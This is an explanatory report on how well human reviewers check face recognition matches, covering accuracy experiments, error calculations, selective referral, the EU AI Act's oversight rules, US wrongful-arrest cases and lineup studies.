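Searches of large galleries can also be very accurate. In 2024 an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15% of the people it should have found, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). Another developer, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), announced that its algorithm achieved top results in NIST's latest one-to-many test. But Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that accuracy still differs between demographic groups.

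All these results come from fairly good photographs. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) warned that its low error rates came from mugshots of cooperative people, and that algorithms did worse on webcam pictures and uncontrolled "wild" images. Algorithms have improved since then, but even a good one can fail on a blurred still. An error rate of 0.2% on mugshots therefore can't be used to predict the accuracy of a search like the one in the Williams case.

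NIST's figures also can't be compared directly with people's test scores. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* explains that tests of algorithms often compare every face with every other, whereas tests of people use pairs that researchers chose for their difficulty. A fair comparison would test people and algorithms on the same pairs.

### People who see a better algorithm's answers

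Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, made such a comparison with 168 pairs of photographs from a test that White and colleagues had created for facial examiners. A neural network developed at the University of Surrey classified all 168 pairs correctly, while members of the public working alone got 74% to 78% right. To give people something to correct, the researchers replaced some of the network's right answers with wrong ones, usually on pairs whose scores were closest to its threshold for a match.

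In five experiments, participants judged 84 pairs on their own and another 84 with the computer's answer on the screen. They were instructed to correct the computer when they thought it was wrong. The table gives the average share of right answers.

| Algorithm's accuracy | What participants saw or knew | Alone | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Label | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6% | Label and similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% |
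| 92.9% | Label, accuracy stated | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | Label, accuracy not stated | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 54.8% | Label, accuracy stated | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% | Label, accuracy not stated | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Advice from an accurate algorithm helped, since control groups who saw no advice did not improve. But people who saw the advice still did worse than the algorithm alone. In the first experiment, they each made about 14 errors in 84 pairs, while the algorithm made two. Even if they accepted both of its errors, they must each have overruled about 12 correct answers, although they knew that the algorithm was right 97.6% of the time.

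Participants also failed to correct many of the computer's errors. On pairs the computer had labelled wrongly, they were less accurate than people who judged the same pairs without the computer's labels, by about five percentage points for same-person pairs and 15 for different-person pairs. These figures are rough because only two pairs of each kind had wrong labels. Adding a similarity score or stating the algorithm's accuracy did not reliably change how much people improved.

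In the last experiment, people did worse than the algorithm even when its mistakes should have been easy to spot. One group saw wrong labels only on pairs that at least 89% of earlier participants had judged correctly, and another saw them only on the pairs that people found hardest. Both algorithms were right 90.5% of the time. Carragher and Hancock expected the first group to fix the easy errors and beat the algorithm, but both groups averaged about 83%, and wrong labels lowered accuracy even on the easy pairs.

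Real errors are often harder to spot than these, because people and the network tended to have trouble with the same pairs. The correlation between people's accuracy and the network's similarity scores was 0.56 for same-person pairs and −0.27 for different-person pairs, where people did slightly worse when the network gave the two faces a higher score. The weaker correlation for different-person pairs is a reason to expect people to be more useful for catching false matches than for recovering missed ones.

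### How far people fall short, and who does better

Poor use of advice can lower accuracy even when both partners have something to contribute. Signal detection theory shows what a perfect combination could achieve. If the person's and the algorithm's errors are unrelated, and each source receives the right weight, the combined sensitivity is:

d′ of the best combination = √(d′ of the person² + d′ of the algorithm²)

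In the first experiment, people alone had a d′ of 1.67 and the algorithm had 3.96, so the best combination would reach about 4.3. That standard is too high here, because a "same" or "different" label conveys less information than a full score, and because people and the algorithm make some of the same errors. But people who saw the algorithm's advice reached 2.34, and they would have reached 3.96 by accepting every label.

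In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the five experiments and compared people's performance with several statistical models of how two judges might combine their answers, ranging from efficient to very inefficient. Performance was closest to the least efficient models, which fits findings from other tasks where people work with automated aids.

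Trust partly explains why people who get advice from a more accurate algorithm still make more errors than it does. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, 160 people judged 40 pairs from the newer Glasgow test without help and 40 with advice that was right 95% of the time. Their average accuracy was 82.2% without the advice and 91.3% with it. The 130 people who said they trusted the system had a median gain of 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who did not.

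But those who trusted the system were worse at catching its mistakes. Of the two pairs with wrong labels, they judged an average of 1.06 correctly, compared with 1.33 for the distrustful group. Without labels, both groups had judged about 1.6 of two similar pairs correctly. An agency that encourages staff to trust an accurate system will probably raise their overall accuracy but make them less likely to catch its errors.

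With the algorithm's advice, 37 of the 160 people beat it by scoring above 95%, and 15 of these had perfect scores. The people who matched or beat the algorithm had averaged 85.7% without its advice, compared with 79.2% for the rest.

This is encouraging, but some of the 37 people who beat the algorithm may have been lucky. The algorithm made only two errors in 40 pairs, so a person could beat it by correcting one and making no new ones. The three people who had scored 100% alone then made one, two and three errors with advice. A second test would show whether the same people could beat the algorithm again. An agency could not identify them by asking how confident they were, since confidence before the test did not reliably correlate with accuracy.

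### Catching false matches without advice

These experiments measured how people respond to advice. Edakoth and colleagues tested whether people can recognize an algorithm's false matches without knowing what it decided. Withholding the decisions removes the effect of labels, which tend to make people answer "same" on weaker evidence.

The researchers ran four commercial algorithms on nearly nine million comparisons of good, passport-style photographs. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds at which one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million comparisons of different people were accepted as matches. They then chose three false matches from each of the three bands between these thresholds, almost always the highest-scoring ones. Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged nine false matches and three true ones from a single algorithm.

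| Band of false match rates | False matches wrongly accepted | False matches caught | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1.81 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | About 10% | About 90% | 1.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 79% | 1.24 |

The acceptance rate for the middle band follows from the published sensitivity and criterion. Even in the strictest band, untrained people caught about 79% of false matches, so review can remove most of these errors. Detection was down from about 91%, which means the share of missed errors more than doubled. Edakoth and colleagues mistakenly write in their discussion that detection itself fell by more than half.

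People's error rates also differed between algorithms with similar technical accuracy. In the strictest band, the published statistics imply that people wrongly accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the four algorithms, 24% from the third and 29% from the fourth. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that before buying an algorithm, agencies should consider how well people can catch its errors. But each algorithm's rate comes from only three pairs of faces, so one very close pair of lookalikes could account for much of the difference. An agency would need to test many more pairs to compare algorithms this way.

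Edakoth and colleagues also warn that strict settings could increase the risk in police work, because reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors. This is consistent with the finding that newer algorithms produce candidate lists that are harder to review. But strict settings leave far fewer errors to catch. In a million comparisons of different people, a threshold of one in 1,000 lets through 1,000 false matches: 900 in the first band, 90 in the second, nine in the third and one above it. At the acceptance rates in the table, reviewers would accept about 88 of these. A threshold of one in 100,000 lets through ten, of which reviewers would accept two or three.

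### Correct results that reviewers overrule

The volunteers accepted only 67% of the true matches. Suppose that an algorithm reports 10,000 matches, of which 10 are false and 9,990 are true, and that reviewers perform as these volunteers did in the strictest band:

false matches caught = 10 × 0.79 ≈ 8  
true matches overruled = 9,990 × 0.33 ≈ 3,300

Review would remove eight errors and create about 3,300. The results would go from 99.9% correct to about 67% correct.

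The test's design exaggerates the number of overruled matches. The researchers chose the true pairs with the lowest scores above the strictest threshold, and these pairs were probably among the hardest to recognize. The four algorithms' sets also overlapped, so the 67% comes from only six different true pairs. The large share of different-person pairs and the scoring of "not sure" answers probably lowered the figure further. Staff who know that nearly every reported match is true would accept more true matches, but also more false ones.

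The problem is smaller at more realistic error rates, but it remains. Members of the public accepted 92% of same-person pairs on the original Glasgow test, and reviewers with that rate would overrule about 800 true matches. If they caught eight of the ten false matches, they could wrongly reject no more than about one true match in 1,260 without adding more errors than they removed. No group of people in these experiments came close to that rate.

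The balance changes when false matches are common. The next table uses the same volunteer error rates and varies only how many of the 10,000 reported matches are false.

| False matches before review | Caught | True matches overruled | Total errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 3,297 | 3,299 |
| 1,000 | 790 | 2,970 | 3,180 |
| 3,000 | 2,370 | 2,310 | 2,940 |
| 5,000 | 3,950 | 1,650 | 2,700 |

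With these rates, review reduces total errors only if more than about 29% of the reported matches are false. That is unlikely at a passport gate with a strict threshold, but quite possible in a police search that always returns a list of candidates. Police images are often poor, though, so reviewers would make more errors than these volunteers did on good photographs.

### Errors with unequal costs

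Counting errors treats a wrongful arrest and a lost lead as equally serious. An agency that weighs their costs should review matches if:

false matches caught × cost of a false match > true matches overruled × cost of overruling one + cost of the review

In the example with 10 false matches, review is worthwhile only if a false match does more than 400 times as much harm as overruling a true one, not counting the cost of the reviewers' time. If reviewers accept 92% of true matches, the figure falls to about 100 times.

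Some agencies might accept such a ratio, since Robert Williams's arrest did far more harm than one unproductive search would have done. The harm from overruling a true match also depends on what happens next. If a traveler only has to answer some questions or give a fingerprint, they are delayed a few minutes. If the agency refuses a passport or drops its only lead in a murder case, the harm is much greater. A reviewer's "different" should therefore usually lead to another check rather than a final rejection. But no border agency could give a third of its travelers another check, however quick each one is.

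### Referring only uncertain pairs

An agency can avoid most of these overruled matches by having people review only the results most likely to be wrong. Carragher and Hancock note that automated passport gates already refer travelers they reject or cannot process for human review. To catch false matches, the gates would also have to refer some of the travelers they accept.

Data from Edakoth and colleagues show how much this could help. Suppose the agency uses a threshold with a false match rate of one in 100,000, and sends reviewers only those matches that would fail a stricter threshold of one in a million. About nine in ten false matches fall in this band, because the stricter threshold has one-tenth the false match rate. Few true matches do, because all four algorithms missed at most 1% of true matches even at the stricter threshold. Of the 10,000 reported matches in the example, reviewers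 would see about nine false matches and at most about 100 true ones.

| Policy | False matches left | True matches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every match | 10 | 0 |
| Volunteers review every match | 2 | About 3,300 |
| Adopt the stricter threshold, without review | 1 | At most 100 |
| Volunteers review only the band | 3 | At most 33 |
| Skilled reviewers review only the band | 2 | At most 10 |

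The last row assumes, for illustration, that skilled reviewers judge 90% of both kinds of pair correctly. Referral catches almost as many false matches as reviewing everything, but wrongly overrules only about a hundredth as many true matches. Compared with adopting the stricter threshold, it leaves one or two more false matches but keeps most of the true matches that threshold would reject. Whether this justifies paying reviewers again depends on the costs.

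Reviewing about 110 pairs instead of 10,000 also makes it practical to use scarce specialists and give them more time. At least one in 12 of the pairs they see would be a false match, instead of one in 1,000, so they would be less likely to get used to accepting everything. The algorithm's scores are also least conclusive for these pairs, so a person has a better chance of improving accuracy. The reviewer should answer without seeing a label. If the reviewer meets the accuracy cut-off for fusion, the agency could then combine that answer with the algorithm's score.

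This calculation is a best case. It assumes good photographs and false matches between ordinary strangers, and none of these studies tested selective referral directly. Someone who deliberately uses a lookalike's passport may score well above the band, and so may a morph. People may also find pairs near the threshold difficult, as the overlap in Carragher and Hancock's data suggests. Because accuracy differs between demographic groups, the same band could catch most false matches in one group but fewer in another.

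Singal (2026), in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, reports that poor quality scores do not always predict matching failures in tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency. An agency that referred every low-quality photograph for review could therefore send reviewers many pairs that the algorithm had matched correctly. Reviewers would be more likely than usual to make mistakes on these pairs. The agency would do better to measure which scores and kinds of image are associated with errors in its own records, and refer those.

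## Human review as a legal and operational safeguard

Laws and police policies often require a person to check a face recognition result before anyone acts on it, so agencies cannot always limit review to the cases where it helps. In the UK, the Data Protection Act 2018 required a person to check any identification decision made by an algorithm, according to *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology* (Ritchie, Cartledge and colleagues, 2021).

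### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The most detailed of these rules is in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. As of July 27, 2026, the text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and "remain aware" of what the article calls "automation bias."

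Being aware of the bias does not remove it. Fysh and Bindemann told students to ignore an algorithm's labels, but wrong labels still lowered their accuracy. The article also does not mention that people may override an algorithm when it is right. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, people who could correct a very accurate algorithm each overruled about 12 of its correct answers.

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes searching a database for an unknown person's face. At least two people must separately verify and confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Both need "the necessary competence, training and authority", but the article sets no minimum accuracy. A passport office could meet the training requirement with a one-day course, even though courses of that kind have not improved face matching.

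EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person rule where the rule is considered disproportionate. A country could therefore drop the second check in police searches, where a false match can lead to an arrest.

None of these duties applies yet, so agencies have about a year to measure how accurate their reviewers are. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the starting date for systems in areas such as law enforcement from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the same new date.

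### What a second reviewer adds

If two equally accurate reviewers must both accept a match, the chance that it passes is:

chance that both accept = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of such matches that one reviewer accepts, and r is the correlation between the two reviewers' decisions. Edakoth and colleagues tested untrained volunteers, who accepted 21% of the hardest false matches and 67% of true ones. The table shows the formula's results for those rates.

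| Reviewers | False matches accepted | True matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One | 21% | 67% |
| Two, unrelated decisions (r = 0) | 4% | 45% |
| Two, partly shared errors (r = 0.3) | 9% | 52% |
| Two, second always agrees (r = 1) | 21% | 67% |

A second reviewer whose errors were unrelated to the first's would remove most of the remaining false matches. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, more than twice as many false matches would get through, and a second reviewer who always agreed with the first would remove none. Requiring both to approve a match also rejects more true matches, about half of them at these rates. Skilled reviewers would reject fewer, but requiring two approvals is always stricter than requiring one.

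Two reviewers can make the same error without speaking to each other, because the same resemblance may fool both. Their errors overlap more if both see the algorithm's label, or if the second sees the first one's answer. The AI Act's explanatory text on its two-person rule, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the two people may work for the same organization and may include the system's operator. The operator may already have seen the ranked list, so an agency that wants two separate judgments has to hide the ranking and the first answer from at least one reviewer.

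### Investigative leads in US policing

Police departments in the United States often use a different safeguard, treating a match as an "investigative lead" that officers may use to start an investigation but must support with other evidence before making an arrest. The New York City police follow such a policy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Investigators send images to a specialist unit, which can reject unsuitable ones, reviews the matches and keeps records. A possible match does not establish probable cause, the reasonable grounds that police need for an arrest. The FBI has trained examiners evaluate every search and requires its agents to corroborate the leads.

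This rule suits what reviewers can do. A name from a search is worth investigating, but it is often wrong when the culprit may not be in the gallery. The rule works only if detectives then investigate.

Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested a man named Dillon for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's, although he told them he had been more than 300 miles away, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. The authorities later cleared him. In his lawsuit, the ACLU alleges that the warrant application left out the poor quality of the probe image and Dillon's distinctive features, which differed from the suspect's. It also allegedly left out a license plate search indicating that his cars had not been in the county around that time.

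If these allegations are true, the judge who approved the warrant could not have caught the error. Much like the supervisor in the Williams case, a judge who reads only that software identified a suspect has less information than the reviewer had.

A Cleveland case raised the same problem. *State v. Tolbert*, a brief by defense lawyers Kessler, Thaxter and colleagues, argues that a detective presented a lead from the search company Clearview to a judge as a positive identification. Clearview's disclaimers describe its results as leads only. Techdirt's *Ohio Judge* reports that both police employees involved in the Clearview search testified that they had never been trained in face recognition.

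### The Kentucky ruling

Courts can give the investigative-lead rule legal force. On November 6, 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence had arrested for check fraud in 2024. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) says prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed he had not been at the bank.

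Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also found "good reason" to believe that no court would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he reached his conclusion. At this stage, the detective cannot rely on qualified immunity, which protects officials from many lawsuits.

The ruling lets the case continue but does not establish what happened, and the detective denies wrongdoing. The ruling came from one district judge and does not bind other courts, but it gives police a reason to document their other evidence before seeking a warrant.

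Deciding what counts as corroboration is harder. A second officer who looks at the same two photographs and agrees that they match is judging the same resemblance again. A witness who picks the suspect from a photo lineup may not provide separate evidence either, because the software chose that suspect for looking like the culprit.

### Lineups that repeat the search's mistake

In July 2026, Argueta and colleagues reported a study of this problem with 104 students. Before each lineup, the students memorized a man's face by sorting eight photographs into pictures of him and pictures of others. After a one-minute break, they saw six photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the man. Five were "fillers", moderately similar men who stood in for the known innocent people in a police lineup. The sixth was either the man himself or the stranger whom an algorithm had ranked as most similar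 to him in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photographs.

| Sixth photograph | Chose that person | Chose a filler | Chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man himself | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Closest stranger from 500 | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| Closest stranger from 5,000 | 9% | 34% | 57% |
| Closest stranger from 24,000 | 20% | 42% | 38% |

Students chose the innocent "suspect" more than twice as often when he came from the largest gallery as when he came from either of the two smaller ones. With the smaller galleries, they chose him only slightly more often than the average filler, who got 6% to 7% of choices. With the largest, they chose him 20% of the time and the average filler about 8%. This difference matters because police know that a filler is innocent, whereas a witness who picks the suspect may send that person to jail.

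The 20% figure is imprecise because it represents 21 choices in 104 lineups with only six lookalikes, so one very close resemblance could have affected it considerably. Two of the six men whom students memorized were also different in the second phase, the only one to use the largest gallery. The study found no reliable increase between 500 and 5,000 photographs. It therefore shows that a close lookalike can mislead witnesses, but it cannot be used to predict the error rate for a gallery of 49 million.

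Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in wrong choices, but the evidence for this is weaker. Students who chose someone rated their confidence on a ten-point scale, averaging 5.8 for the smallest gallery, 5.4 for the middle one and 6.2 for the largest. Only the difference between the two larger galleries was statistically reliable, and the averages include students who chose fillers.

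These figures can show how much a lineup adds to a search. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 police searches, reviewers made 520 selections, of which 180 were right and 340 were wrong. Suppose that police put all 520 people in lineups and witnesses behaved like these students:

culprits identified = 180 × 0.55 ≈ 99  
innocent people identified = 340 × 0.20 = 68

About 59% of the people witnesses identified would be guilty, up from 35% before the lineup, so about four in ten of the resulting arrests would be wrong. At the 8% rate from the smallest gallery, witnesses would identify only about 27 innocent people, and 79% of their identifications would be right.

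Real witnesses may do worse, because they often see a culprit briefly and under stress, and view a lineup much later. Sometimes the person viewing the lineup did not see the crime in person. In the Williams case, that person worked for the store's insurance company and had seen only the video, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Police sometimes arrest a person even when a face recognition match clearly conflicts with other evidence. Despite New York's policy, police there arrested Trevis Williams after a search returned him as a possible match and the victim chose him from a lineup. He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had first described.

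### Indiana's rule on lineups

Under a 2026 Indiana law quoted by Argueta and colleagues, police who use face recognition to identify a suspect may not hold a lineup unless other evidence supports the belief that the suspect committed the crime. Detroit's police have a similar policy. The Indiana law follows a recommendation of the American Psychological Association that police should have evidence-based grounds for suspecting someone before showing that person to a witness.

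In the invented example, requiring other evidence would remove many of the 340 innocent people before a witness saw them. How many would depend on the evidence. The rule would achieve little if a court accepted another officer's opinion of the same photographs, and much more if police had to show, for instance, that the suspect was near the crime scene.

Under Indiana's approach, police may be unable to pursue a correct match when the photograph and the witness are the only leads. This drawback is easier to justify when the gallery is very large or the probe image is poor, because the match is then more likely to be wrong.

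### The case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the required oversight. In his view, the policies still make faulty or controversial systems seem safe enough to adopt, and they let the agency and the software's developer blame the employee who failed to catch an error.

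Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review that justification before the agency could adopt the system.

Much of the evidence on face matching supports Green's concern. Passport staff with years of experience did no better than students, people often followed wrong labels, and training courses raised confidence without raising accuracy. Osorio's lawsuit also shows how responsibility can fall on an individual. In his complaint, Osorio cites the department's investigative-lead policy as a standard the detective failed to meet. Blaming the detective may be fair if he ignored the policy, but it leaves open whether the department trained him or checked that anyone followed it.

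Regulators can still hold the organization responsible. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and employees confronted customers because of false alerts. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the US Federal Trade Commission faulted the company for failing to train staff, test the system or track false alerts, and banned it from using the technology in stores for five years.

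Other evidence suggests that people can do this job. Untrained volunteers who did not see the algorithm's decisions caught most of its false matches, facial examiners did better than untrained people at rejecting wrong candidates, and averaging separate ratings improved accuracy. Tested, well-selected reviewers who work independently can therefore catch many errors. But these results do not justify a rule that accepts human review regardless of who does it or how, and an agency that has never measured its reviewers' performance cannot answer Green's objection.

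### Requirements for effective review

An agency should first measure how accurately each reviewer judges the kinds of images it handles, with separate rates for false alarms and missed matches. The test needs many image pairs to measure these rates reliably. If a reviewer's actual false alarm rate is 10%, a test with 20 different-person pairs could easily give a result anywhere from 0% to 20%. With about 140 such pairs, the result would usually fall within five percentage points of the actual rate. The agency can then assign difficult cases to its best reviewers and give other work to those who do poorly.

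Test scores may not reflect how reviewers perform on a normal day, so the agency should also insert cases with known answers into the regular workload. If a reviewer checks 60 candidate lists a day for 220 days a year, and 2% of the lists are tests, the reviewer sees about 264 tests a year. If half of those contain no correct match, they provide about 132 chances to measure false alarms. The agency must make sure nobody investigates a person chosen in a test. These cases would mainly measure reviewers' accuracy, since occasional batches of mismatches did little to keep people alert in Papesh's experiments.

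A second reviewer should work without knowing the first one's answer. Showing that reviewer only the probe and the chosen photograph reveals the answer. The agency could instead show the chosen candidate among several close candidates, in shuffled order and without scores. A second reviewer who picks the same person from this set provides better evidence than one who approves a single pair. If the two reviewers disagree, the agency should tell investigators instead of asking the reviewers to settle on one answer.

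Both reviewers should write down their reasons and confidence before they see the scores or discuss the case, and record any later change. They should also record the quality of the probe image, how many candidates they examined, and any differences between the faces. Written reasons let a judge or defense lawyer see how weak a match may be, though they do not make the match correct. The Federation of American Scientists also suggests regular independent audits, published figures on searches and errors, and consequences in court when police ignore required procedures.

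Police need evidence from outside the image before they arrest anyone or hold a lineup. They can test that evidence by asking whether they would expect to find it if the suspect were an innocent lookalike. A second officer would often see the resemblance too, but police would not expect to find an innocent lookalike's fingerprints at the scene or phone nearby. Police should also look for evidence that could clear the suspect, such as travel records or a clear difference in height.

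These measures take time and money, and the evidence for them comes mostly from separate laboratory experiments. An agency that adopts them should compare its error rates before and after. If its reviewers still add more errors than they remove, it should change who reviews the matches or which ones they see.

### Human checks on other AI outputs

Article 14's general duties also cover high-risk AI in areas such as hiring, education and credit, but its two-person rule does not. People also rely too much or too little on machines outside face recognition. Pearson and colleagues trace the problem to aviation, and Bartlett and colleagues found that people combined their own judgment with a face recognition algorithm's about as inefficiently as they do with automated aids in other tasks. Green's argument concerns government algorithms in general.

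These error rates do not apply to human review in other fields. Matching strangers' faces is unusual in that people seldom improve through ordinary practice, and professionals in other fields may learn more from experience. They may also have a better way to check a machine's answer than making the same judgment themselves. For example, a programmer can run code that an AI has written.

Reviewers' accuracy can be harder to measure in other fields than in face recognition. Two photographs either show the same person or they do not, so an agency can test reviewers on pairs for which it knows the answer. A bank that rejects a loan applicant usually never learns whether that person would have repaid, so it cannot easily tell whether an employee was right to overrule the software.
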